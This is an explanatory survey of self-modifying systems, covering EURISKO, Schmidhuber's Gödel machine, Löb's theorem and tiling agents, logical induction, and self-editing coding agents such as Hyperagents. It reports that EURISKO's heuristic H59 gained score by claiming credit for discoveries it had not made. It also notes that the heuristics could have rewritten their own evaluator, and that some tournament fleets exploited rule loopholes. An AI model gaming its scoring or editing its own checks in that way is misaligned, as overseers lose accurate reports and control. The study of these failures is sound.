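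EURISKO had less success revising another heuristic, H12. Because H12 had worked many times, and a general heuristic was to broaden anything with a good record, EURISKO replaced an "and" with an "or" in H12's quick relevance test. The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than before, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The heuristic against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent, as did a variant of one of the others.

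### How deep the changes went

R26′ would define the same new concepts as R26 if both ran on the same material. EURISKO had changed only the conditions for using the rule, so the result was a better heuristic, not a new rule of inference.

Some of EURISKO's heuristics are harder to classify. In one of them, the program takes a typical example of a new concept, lists its properties, and checks whether the other examples share them. For numbers with exactly three divisors, it starts from 9, which is odd, a perfect square and one more than a power of 2. Being a perfect square is the only one of these properties shared by all the other examples found so far (4, 25 and 49), so the program conjectures that every such number is a perfect square. Changing this heuristic could lead to different conjectures from the same examples, so it looks rather like a rule of inference. But its output is a conjecture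 for further testing, so a bad version would mainly waste time.

EURISKO also added to the vocabulary in which it stored ideas. When it began designing microchips, the slot for a device's parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on, and adapted its existing heuristics to use them. This comes closer to changing the range of hypotheses. The new slots made some ideas much easier to reach, but Lisp could already express anything that they could.

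### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and fleet designs usually decided the battles. EURISKO altered a fleet, simulated a battle against an earlier version, and looked for general rules that would have favoured the winner. It tested these rules against past battles and used those that passed to guide its next changes. By the time Lenat wrote up the work, EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game.

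Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns, and EURISKO had started from a similar fleet. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. After four exchanges, EURISKO was ahead by 46 ships to 1. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to rule out its strangest designs, and it won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

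Lenat admitted that these designs exploited loopholes and contained little insight into naval warfare. For instance, under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The program did well in microchip design too. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report some novel designs and design rules in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, and one of the program's devices computed two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and judged 200 of them interesting. Of those, 11 were valuable new heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. He thought mathematicians might already have exhausted those fields.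 He did best in areas where few people had looked and a program could simulate the results. This fits Cao and Yang's more general observation that automated discovery has advanced fastest where candidates can be checked quickly and with few resources.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. He added 146 concepts about the game by hand and supplied the first fleet. After each night's run, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. By his account, EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

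### The heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first they couldn't see what it was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it gained Worth from discoveries to which it had contributed nothing.

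EURISKO had selected H59 for its score, but H59 had raised that score without doing useful work. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, so they could have altered any safeguard written there, including a better scoring rule. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, because the evaluator was unreliable when the heuristics it judged could rewrite it. Anyone who builds a modern agent that edits its own code faces the same problem.

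The rest of the program remained open to change, sometimes with odd results. One heuristic that EURISKO wrote was to delete all machine-written heuristics because they were terrible. By luck, it was among the first that EURISKO deleted. EURISKO could also rewrite the main loop that chose its tasks and heuristics. Lenat had designed the loop to allow this, but every attempt produced bugs.

### How much came from Lisp, and how much from Lenat

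Lenat later thought that AM's success owed a good deal to luck. He explains in his 1983 papers that AM was exploring short Lisp programs, and that Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that a small change to a short program often gives another sensible piece of mathematics. He developed this view with John Seely Brown in their 1984 paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, where they look back at AM, which they had once expected to extend simply by adding heuristics as another subject for it to study.

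If they are right, Lisp's designers deserve some of the credit for AM's discoveries. Lenat answered that a programmer can deliberately create a good match between ideas and notation, and that EURISKO's slots did this for heuristics. His experience partly supports him. EURISKO's changes often made sense when it altered Lisp functions that he had broken into slots, but its changes to ordinary code usually caused errors. Lenat admitted, however, that his argument was circular, since he had drawn his explanation from the same successes and failures it was supposed to explain.

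Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM had done interesting and novel things but called it a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies into why it succeeded or failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gave Lenat more credit for going back to explain AM's problems, which AI researchers seldom did then. He also noted that the automated super-mathematicians that had seemed possible after AM never appeared.

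Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who was working on self-modifying learning systems himself, made a different criticism in 1987. As Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe it, he argued that EURISKO's practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. On this view the program had no evaluator of its own that it could rely on. (Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors.)

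Lenat concedes much of this criticism in his 60/40 estimate, but not all of it. EURISKO compared the fleets in simulated battles overnight without his help, and it archived R26 because of its falling score. The criticism is stronger for the heuristics that lasted, because many of them had to survive both the program's scoring and Lenat's morning review. Lenat reports no run in which he left the heuristics alone, so his results cannot show how much his reviews mattered.

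Such a run may now be possible. For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle seemed to have the code. White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* how it was found in November 2023. Lenat's thesis gave the names of AM's files, and a search for those names led to an archive of old Stanford computer files that contained both programs. Since then, seveno4 has published *EURISKO*, a version of that program that runs on Medley, a modern release of the Lisp system Lenat used. The tournament work would still be hard to repeat exactly, because it was done on Xerox machines whose saved memory has probably not survived.

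### Changing rules of inference as a repair

EURISKO revised its heuristics mainly in search of better ones. Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), propose that a system should revise itself when something goes wrong. In their "metacognitive loop", a system compares what happens with what it expected, assesses any mismatch, and tries to correct it. They mention a driverless vehicle that kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. If it had expected to move forward and noticed that it wasn't, it could at least have tried something else.

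The possible repairs they list include retraining old behaviours, learning new words and changing the system's rules of inference. Their overview of the systems they had built covers robot navigation, planning, conversation with people and the repair of contradictions, but no system that changed its rules of inference. The logic underlying their work does let a program reason about its own earlier reasoning. If the program believes both P and not-P at one step, a fixed rule records the contradiction at the next. The program can then stop relying on either belief, but the rule stays the same.

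EURISKO could change its heuristics and the slots in which it stored ideas, but not the protected code that Lenat added after H59. Most of the changes came from its own heuristics. Which changes were kept depended on performance records, simulated battles and Lenat's judgment.

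## The Gödel machine and the limit set by Löb's theorem

EURISKO kept a new heuristic if it scored well, so H59 could raise its score by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Requiring a proof instead of a score makes this kind of cheating harder. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had criticised EURISKO for relying on its user, later designed a theoretical machine that rewrites its own software only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements about a formal system can be expressed within that system. In principle the machine can replace even its own axioms and rules of inference. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, limits what such a machine can prove about a successor that reasons as it does.

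### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that receives inputs and sends outputs in discrete steps. Its initial program has two parts that run side by side. One part interacts with the outside world, using whatever method the designer chose. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole program.

The designer also supplies a goal in the form of a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

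u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the contents of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the machine's last step, and E stands for the expected value.

The proof searcher starts from axioms stored in the program. They describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- what instructions and actions cost, and which inputs count as rewards
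- whatever the designer knows about the surroundings, which may be no more than a range of possible probabilities
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory
- the contents of the memory at the start, including the program itself
- the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself. Programmers have long known, for example, how to write programs that print their own text.

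The searcher tries short programs that write proofs, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. Only six instructions can alter a proof. One adds an axiom, and another applies a stored rule of inference, such as modus ponens, to two earlier lines. A third reads part of the memory and records the result as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. No instruction can add an unjustified line, so every proof is correct.

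The program that writes the proof also writes a candidate replacement for the machine's software. The machine runs the candidate once it has proved a "target theorem" of this form:

u(run the candidate at time t) > u(keep the present program at time t)

The time t lies slightly in the future, because the machine needs a moment to check the theorem and act on it. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. For example, Schmidhuber thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the few steps the change takes, whatever the exact gain.

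### What it may rewrite, and how good the result is

The candidate can overwrite everything in memory except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock. A small rewrite might change only how the machine divides its time between searching for proofs and interacting with the world. A larger one might replace the axioms with theorems derived from them, so that later proofs are shorter. The machine could even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old function, so it cannot give itself imaginary rewards. If its best option is to repeat one action forever as quickly as possible, it might delete the proof searcher.

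Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the target theorem covers everything the present program would go on to do, including any better candidate it would find later. If waiting for a larger improvement were better than taking a small one now, the inequality would therefore be false, and the machine would not make the rewrite.

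This claim is narrower than the name suggests, because it compares the candidate only with what this searcher would find, given these axioms and this utility function, and not with every possible program. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the theorem needs them to be true. Suppose the designer includes an axiom that a robot's battery lasts ten hours, when it lasts five. This contradicts none of the other axioms, but it could let the machine prove that its best plan is an eight-hour trip across a desert.

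The machine must also ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic always leaves some truths unproved, and some useful rewrites may depend on those truths. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits.

Nobody seems to have built a working Gödel machine, and Schmidhuber left open which theorems a practical version should start with. An obvious difficulty is how long the search takes. The searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks with the program's length. If the language has ten instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so the machine may need around 10²⁰ times as long to find the proof as that program would take to write it. Schmidhuber proves that his search method is optimal in a sense that ignores constant factors like this one. He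 hopes the machine will reduce them by rewriting its searcher, but it must first find a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, call the approach impractical. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical systems have replaced its guarantees with statistical approximations. Several coding agents are named after the Gödel machine, but they test whether their changes help instead of proving it.

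### Löb's theorem

Suppose T is a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in T is a string of symbols, and we can code any string as a number, so T can express "T proves P" as a statement about numbers. Logicians write this statement as □P, and write T ⊢ P to say that T does prove P.

One would expect T to prove □P → P for every P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. Martin Löb showed that T proves this only for statements that it proves anyway:

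If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

For example, Peano arithmetic may or may not be able to prove Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. If it can't, it also can't prove the apparently trivial statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true".

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then P." Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists, so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. Suppose that T ⊢ □P → P.

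1. Working inside T, assume □L. Then T proves L, and therefore also □L → P. T can check its own proof of L, so it proves □L as well. By modus ponens it proves P. This argument shows that T ⊢ □L → □P.
2. Together with □P → P, this gives T ⊢ □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. T can check that proof, so T ⊢ □L.
5. Steps 2 and 4 give T ⊢ P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also cannot prove its own soundness, that everything it proves is true, because T would then have to prove □P → P for every P, and so would prove every statement.

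Löb's theorem matters when we want a guarantee that covers proofs nobody has seen yet. If we already have a proof of P in T, we don't need □P → P to derive P, so the theorem casts no doubt on that proof.

### Approving a successor

A machine that builds a successor needs exactly that kind of guarantee. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They imagine an agent that takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The successor may be faster, or may meet situations that the original agent cannot foresee, so the original agent doesn't know which actions it will take. It has to argue in general terms:

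1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □P → P. If T proved it for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action achieves the goal, including disastrous ones. So the agent cannot approve a successor with the same standards. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

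The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can show that T₉₉ is sound, so it can build a successor that uses T₉₉. That successor can build one that uses T₉₈. A machine meant to improve itself would therefore be able to prove less after each replacement. After a hundred replacements it would use T₀, and the series has no weaker system for the next successor. Starting with a higher system would allow more replacements, but they would still end at T₀.

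The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty. Schmidhuber says it makes its first rewrite only if the rewrite is provably useful for all the later ones it prepares for. If the new program keeps the same axioms and goes on rewriting itself, the machine apparently has to prove that target theorems it hasn't found yet will be true. Some rewrites avoid this. For example, if the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever, it can prove that it should switch to a program that does only that. But doubling the speed of the proof searcher is less straightforward than it looks, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good.

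The Löbian obstacle arises whenever an agent has to vouch for proofs that it hasn't seen, and the main reason to build a cleverer successor is that it will find such proofs. Some critics doubt that the obstacle matters much in practice. They note that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can settle every question about every program, and that the unprovable cases seldom come up. But the Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on an unusual program.

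### Adding a statement of consistency

A system can't prove its own consistency, but we can add a new axiom stating that it is consistent. Let Con(T) be the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. The system T + Con(T) proves Con(T), which T can't. The new system can't prove its own consistency either, but we can add that as another axiom and continue in the same way. Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). After infinitely many steps, he gathered all the axioms so far into one system and started again.

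Turing showed that sequences of this kind can reach every truth of the form "every whole number has property F", if a calculation can check F for each number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman used a stronger axiom at each step, namely that if T proves a claim for each number separately, the claim holds for all numbers. He showed that his sequences can reach every truth of arithmetic.

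This does not give anyone a method for finding truths, although it sounds like an escape from Gödel's theorem. There are many ways to specify the infinite list of axioms gathered so far, and what the next system proves depends on which one we choose. To prove a given true statement, Turing specified the list so that it would produce a contradiction if the statement were false. We can therefore be sure that the list produces no contradiction only if we already know that the statement is true.

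Even the first step needs some justification from outside T, and T's consistency is not enough. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This axiom is false, but Peano arithmetic can't refute it, because that would mean proving its own consistency. T is therefore consistent, and Con(T) is true. But T proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and so that T, which contains Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent too. Adding the true statement Con(T) to T therefore produces a contradiction.

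The step is safe if everything T proves is true. Most people who add Con(T) to Peano arithmetic do so because they think its axioms are true of the whole numbers, and true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. Their confidence comes from their understanding of numbers, not from a proof in T.

A programmer could write a program that automatically adds these consistency statements as axioms, which would let it prove new theorems. But T together with everything the program will ever add is also a formal system, and if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The program would be extending its logic by a procedure that someone else had judged to be safe.

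Although Carroll's Tortoise showed that a premise cannot replace a rule, an axiom of this kind is more powerful than the corresponding rule, which lets T conclude P once it has proved □P. If everything T proves is true, the rule produces no new theorems, because whenever T has proved □P, □P is true and T can already prove P. The axiom □P → P can produce new ones because we can use it in an argument that only supposes □P.

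### Ways round the obstacle

A machine can avoid the obstacle if it only has to show that its successor's system proves nothing that its own system can't, which is a weaker claim than soundness. A Gödel machine that replaced its axioms with theorems derived from them could show this, but it could not prove anything new.

A designer can also put the axioms and the evaluator in a fixed layer, much as Lenat protected part of EURISKO's code. The machine can then improve its search methods while people vouch for the logic. But it can't improve the logic or correct any mistakes the designer made in it.

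Limiting the length of proofs helps less than it might seem. For any particular P, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most a million symbols, then P", because a proof in T could in principle check every possible proof up to that length. But this would take far too long, and Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length rules out many general shortcuts.

Benja Fallenstein found a way to continue the chain of weaker systems forever. Each system Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that if standard set theory has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. As long as set theory is consistent, every system in the sequence can prove that this condition holds and therefore that the next system is consistent. An agent could hand over to successors indefinitely, though each would still be weaker than the last.

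Knowing that a successor's system is consistent is enough for some goals. If a consistent system proves that a simulated reactor will never overheat, then it never will, because if it did, the system could prove that too by running through the simulation, and would contradict itself. This argument doesn't work for a goal that something should eventually happen. With such goals, even full confidence in a successor's proofs leads to trouble, as Yudkowsky pointed out in his "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will make sure of this, so it does nothing. Each successor reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

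### Logical induction

All of these proposals require certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore be very confident in its future conclusions without being able to prove that they will all be true. In the same year, Paul Christiano and others proposed a system that could consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but no practical computer could run it.

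*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, can assign a 60% probability to a mathematical claim it hasn't yet proved. Such claims include the results of computations that would take too long to run and statements about the inductor's own probabilities. A standard Bayesian reasoner can't be uncertain in this way because its probabilities must already reflect every logical consequence of its beliefs.

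Garrabrant and colleagues explain their approach in terms of a stock market. A share in a statement P pays $1 if P is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Each day an ordinary theorem prover outputs more theorems, and traders buy and sell at that day's prices. Each trader is a program whose decision time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

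For example, suppose that on day n the market sets a price for "the 10ⁿ-th decimal digit of π is 7". The traders soon have no time to calculate these digits. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share every day and gain an average of about 10 cents on each, with no limit to the total. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents.

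Market prices can also reflect a truth before the theorem prover confirms it. Suppose a program always prints 0, but the theorem prover needs many years to confirm each output. A trader can buy a share in "the n-th output is 0" whenever the price is low, and every share eventually pays $1. The prices must therefore approach $1 long before the theorem prover confirms the outputs.

The algorithm works through a growing list of possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into a single trader. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot gain more than a tiny amount, whatever turns out to be true. A theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders must respond gradually to price changes.

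Using prices also lets the inductor handle statements that would be paradoxical if it had to accept or reject them outright. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is clearly below 50 cents, the statement is true and buyers profit, while if it is clearly above, the statement is false and sellers profit. The price therefore settles very close to 50 cents, where no trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below.

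Critch, in *Logical Induction*, a set of slides about the same work, gives a result on consistency. Let con(n) say that the axioms lead to no contradiction in a proof of n symbols or fewer, and let ℙₙ be the inductor's probabilities on day n. Then

lim ℙₙ(con(n)) = 1 as n → ∞.

The same is true if we replace con(n) with con(f(n)) for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The inductor therefore becomes almost certain that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to lengths that no computer could ever search. As with the program that prints 0, a long enough check would prove each of these statements, so a trader who buys shares in them always gets paid. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the probability of Con(T), which covers proofs of every length, approaches a limit below 1.

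A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. Roughly, its current probability for P, given that it will later assign P at least 80%, is about 80% or more. This resembles the step from "T proves P" to P, which the agent with a fixed formal system could not take. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), this trust follows from the same market criterion as the inductor's other properties.

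These guarantees apply in the long run, so they constrain the probabilities on any particular day only loosely. Demski and colleagues note that the early probabilities can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful. The inductor's trust extends to its own later beliefs, produced by the same algorithm, but not to a program it has rewritten.

A logical inductor also keeps its axioms, theorem prover and procedure for setting prices fixed. Some traders lose money while others gain influence over the prices, much as EURISKO's heuristics lost or gained Worth. These changes are belief updating, even though the beliefs include some about logic and about the inductor itself.

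### From trusting beliefs to trusting choices

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent would have no reason to change how it makes decisions. They call this property tiling, because the same way of deciding repeats over time, like the pattern on a tiled floor.

They begin with an agent that chooses in advance how it will respond to every situation it might meet. They assume that the results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but it is of little use for understanding trust, because the agent's later self has nothing left to decide. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, by contrast, had wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly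 what it would do.

Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that makes each decision as it arises. Such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then must choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice was probably red, it will press red, so it could do better by changing how it decides.

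Demski and colleagues' theorem for this agent assumes that such cases don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one situation and can't set off further modifications. The agent must be able to estimate the value of its best action before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Under these and a few other conditions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and acknowledge that some assumptions are unrealistically strong.

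They would like to replace these assumptions with an account based on logical induction, but they haven't yet found one that works. An agent that relies on plans it would have made in advance needs sensible early beliefs, which a logical inductor lacks. The agent also has to consider the different states of belief it might end up in, but at any time a logical inductor has set prices for only finitely many statements, all shorter than a full description of its beliefs. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski produced no tiling theorem.

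Even a complete tiling theorem would answer only part of the question about self-revision. It would show when an agent has no reason to replace its current method of making decisions, but an agent that improves its reasoning must also be able to recognise a better method.

A Gödel machine could change its heuristics, axioms, rules of inference and utility function, and Schmidhuber suggests that it might build itself faster hardware. It could not overwrite the few items in memory that the hardware controls, such as the clock. Its proof searcher would propose each change, and the machine would adopt the change only after proving from its current axioms that it served its current goal.

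## Coding agents that edit their own code

Since 2025 several groups have built systems that are named after the Gödel machine but test each rewrite instead of proving that it is worthwhile. Each is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Because the agent is itself software, researchers can give it its own source code to edit and see whether the new version does better.

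A coding agent that edits its own code consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness contains the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for when to call the model again. The agent can change a great deal about how it works by rewriting the harness, while the model's weights stay frozen.

### Tests in place of proofs

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It starts with one coding agent and repeats these steps:

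1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Have a language model study one of that agent's failures and write an instruction for improving it.
3. Let the agent carry out the instruction on its own code.
4. Test the new version on coding tasks and, if it runs, add it to the archive.

A new version can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a change that doesn't help now may become useful after another change. The archive also partly makes up for giving up proofs. A good test score on some tasks does not guarantee a good score on others, let alone that the next round of changes will go well. But if a series of changes goes wrong, the system can branch off from an older agent.

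One of its benchmarks was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The agent receives code and a description of a change to make, and it succeeds if its version passes every test. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks. The improvement therefore partly carried over to new exercises.

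The system could not edit its rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. It also could not edit the instruction-writing step, as Zhang and colleagues explain in *Hyperagents*, a follow-up that first appeared in March 2026. In that step, a prompt written by the researchers gave a language model the agent's code, a log of its attempt, the test results and the private tests, which the agent never saw during its attempt. The prompt asked for one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability, written as a request to a software engineer. The agent could become better at carrying out these requests, but it could not change how the system produced them.

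Better coding made the system better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. This does not hold for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of poetry, where learning to write better poems would not make an agent better at modifying its own program.

### Letting the proposer edit itself

*Hyperagents* combines a task solver, which does the work, and a proposer, which edits code, in one program called a hyperagent. The proposer can rewrite itself because it is part of the code it edits. This avoids the regress of adding a separate program to improve the instruction-writing step, since that program would also be fixed and would need another program to improve it.

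The initial proposer was very simple. It had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It was also given the location of the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. Its main instruction was to "modify any part of the codebase", with no advice on what to look for.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two tasks besides coding. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a leading conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent wrote a reward function, which is a formula that scores a robot's movements. A training program then used the formula to teach a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

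They ran each method five times for 100 rounds and tested the best agent from each run on tasks not used in the search. The table gives the median scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed proposer | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
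| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The comparison with a fixed proposer matters most here because it isolates the effect of letting the proposer change. On paper review, the self-editing version scored 0.710 and the fixed one 0.0, but the gap mostly doesn't reflect a difference in judgment. Bad judgment alone would not produce a score of zero, since one agent in these experiments accepted 99% of papers and was still right 49% of the time. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and most runs with a fixed proposer evidently never got past a basic obstacle of this sort. The self-editing proposer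 did, and its agents then reviewed papers well. The existing human-designed reviewer, which scored 0.630, is a fairer baseline for their performance.

The difference on robot reward design, 0.372 against 0.213, is smaller but easier to interpret, because both methods produced reward functions that worked to some extent. The hyperagents nearly always found functions that made the robot jump, while the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on functions that only made it stand tall.

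That hand-customised version is also the strongest baseline. The researchers had rewritten its instruction step for the new tasks, and it came close to the hyperagents on both. The hyperagents' lead was not statistically significant. Self-editing therefore did about as well as customisation by hand, which is a useful result but a more modest one than the comparison with zero suggests. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the original system, which was designed for coding.

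### Moving the proposer to a new subject

If a proposer has become better at making improvements in general, it should also help with a task it has never worked on. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot experiments and gave them a new task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They stopped the proposer from changing any further and let it make up to 50 new versions of the task solver. They then measured the gain:

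gain = test score of the best new task solver − test score of the original one.

Moving the whole hyperagent to a new task gave a median gain of 0.630. Moving only the proposer and pairing it with the simple starting task solver gave 0.620. Moving only the task solver gave 0.100, and moving neither gave 0.0. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the proposer. Proposers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the new task, so that system's good results elsewhere had depended on the instructions people wrote for it.

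This is the best evidence in the study that a system improved its own way of making improvements, but it has weaknesses. The task solvers again started from zero, and the simple one did so because of its answer format. Part of the gain may therefore come from the proposer being good at fixing formats. The result for the task solver alone was also very uneven, with a confidence interval from 0.0 to 0.560. Zhang and colleagues had also chosen each transferred agent because its descendants had improved quickly in the earlier experiment.

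A longer experiment suggests that transfer mainly sped up improvement. With 200 rounds and a proposer that could keep editing itself, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 on mathematics grading, while those that started with the transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that was not significant. The transferred proposers had reached 0.630 in 50 rounds.

### Notes on earlier mistakes

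The proposers' additions to their own code included a performance tracker, which recorded each generation's score and compared recent averages with earlier ones, and a memory file, which nobody had told them to create. The memory file held conclusions as well as scores. In one run, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Later changes overcorrected, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. The proposer noted that phrases such as "critical yet fair" had made the reviewer too lenient. It replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers unless their contribution was clearly valuable.

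EURISKO had also responded to a mistake by writing a heuristic against replacing "and" with "or". The hyperagent's process is closer to the loop that Anderson and Perlis proposed, in which a system detects a problem, works out its cause and attempts a repair. One hyperagent added a check that warned the proposer when nearly all the reviewer's answers were the same. The check flagged the agent that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the correction.

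The memory entries are beliefs, and storing a new one only updates the system's beliefs. But the proposer also wrote the code that stores the entries and reads them before the next edit, and that code is a new method for deciding what to try. The tracker is also a method. In the terms used to describe EURISKO, these methods are improved heuristics, and some are heuristics for finding other improvements.

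The revised reviewing instructions are harder to classify. The agent might accept a paper under the old instructions and reject the same paper under the new ones, so the revision changes the standard it uses to reach a conclusion, and therefore its framework. But the weights of the agent's language model still determine how it interprets the instructions.

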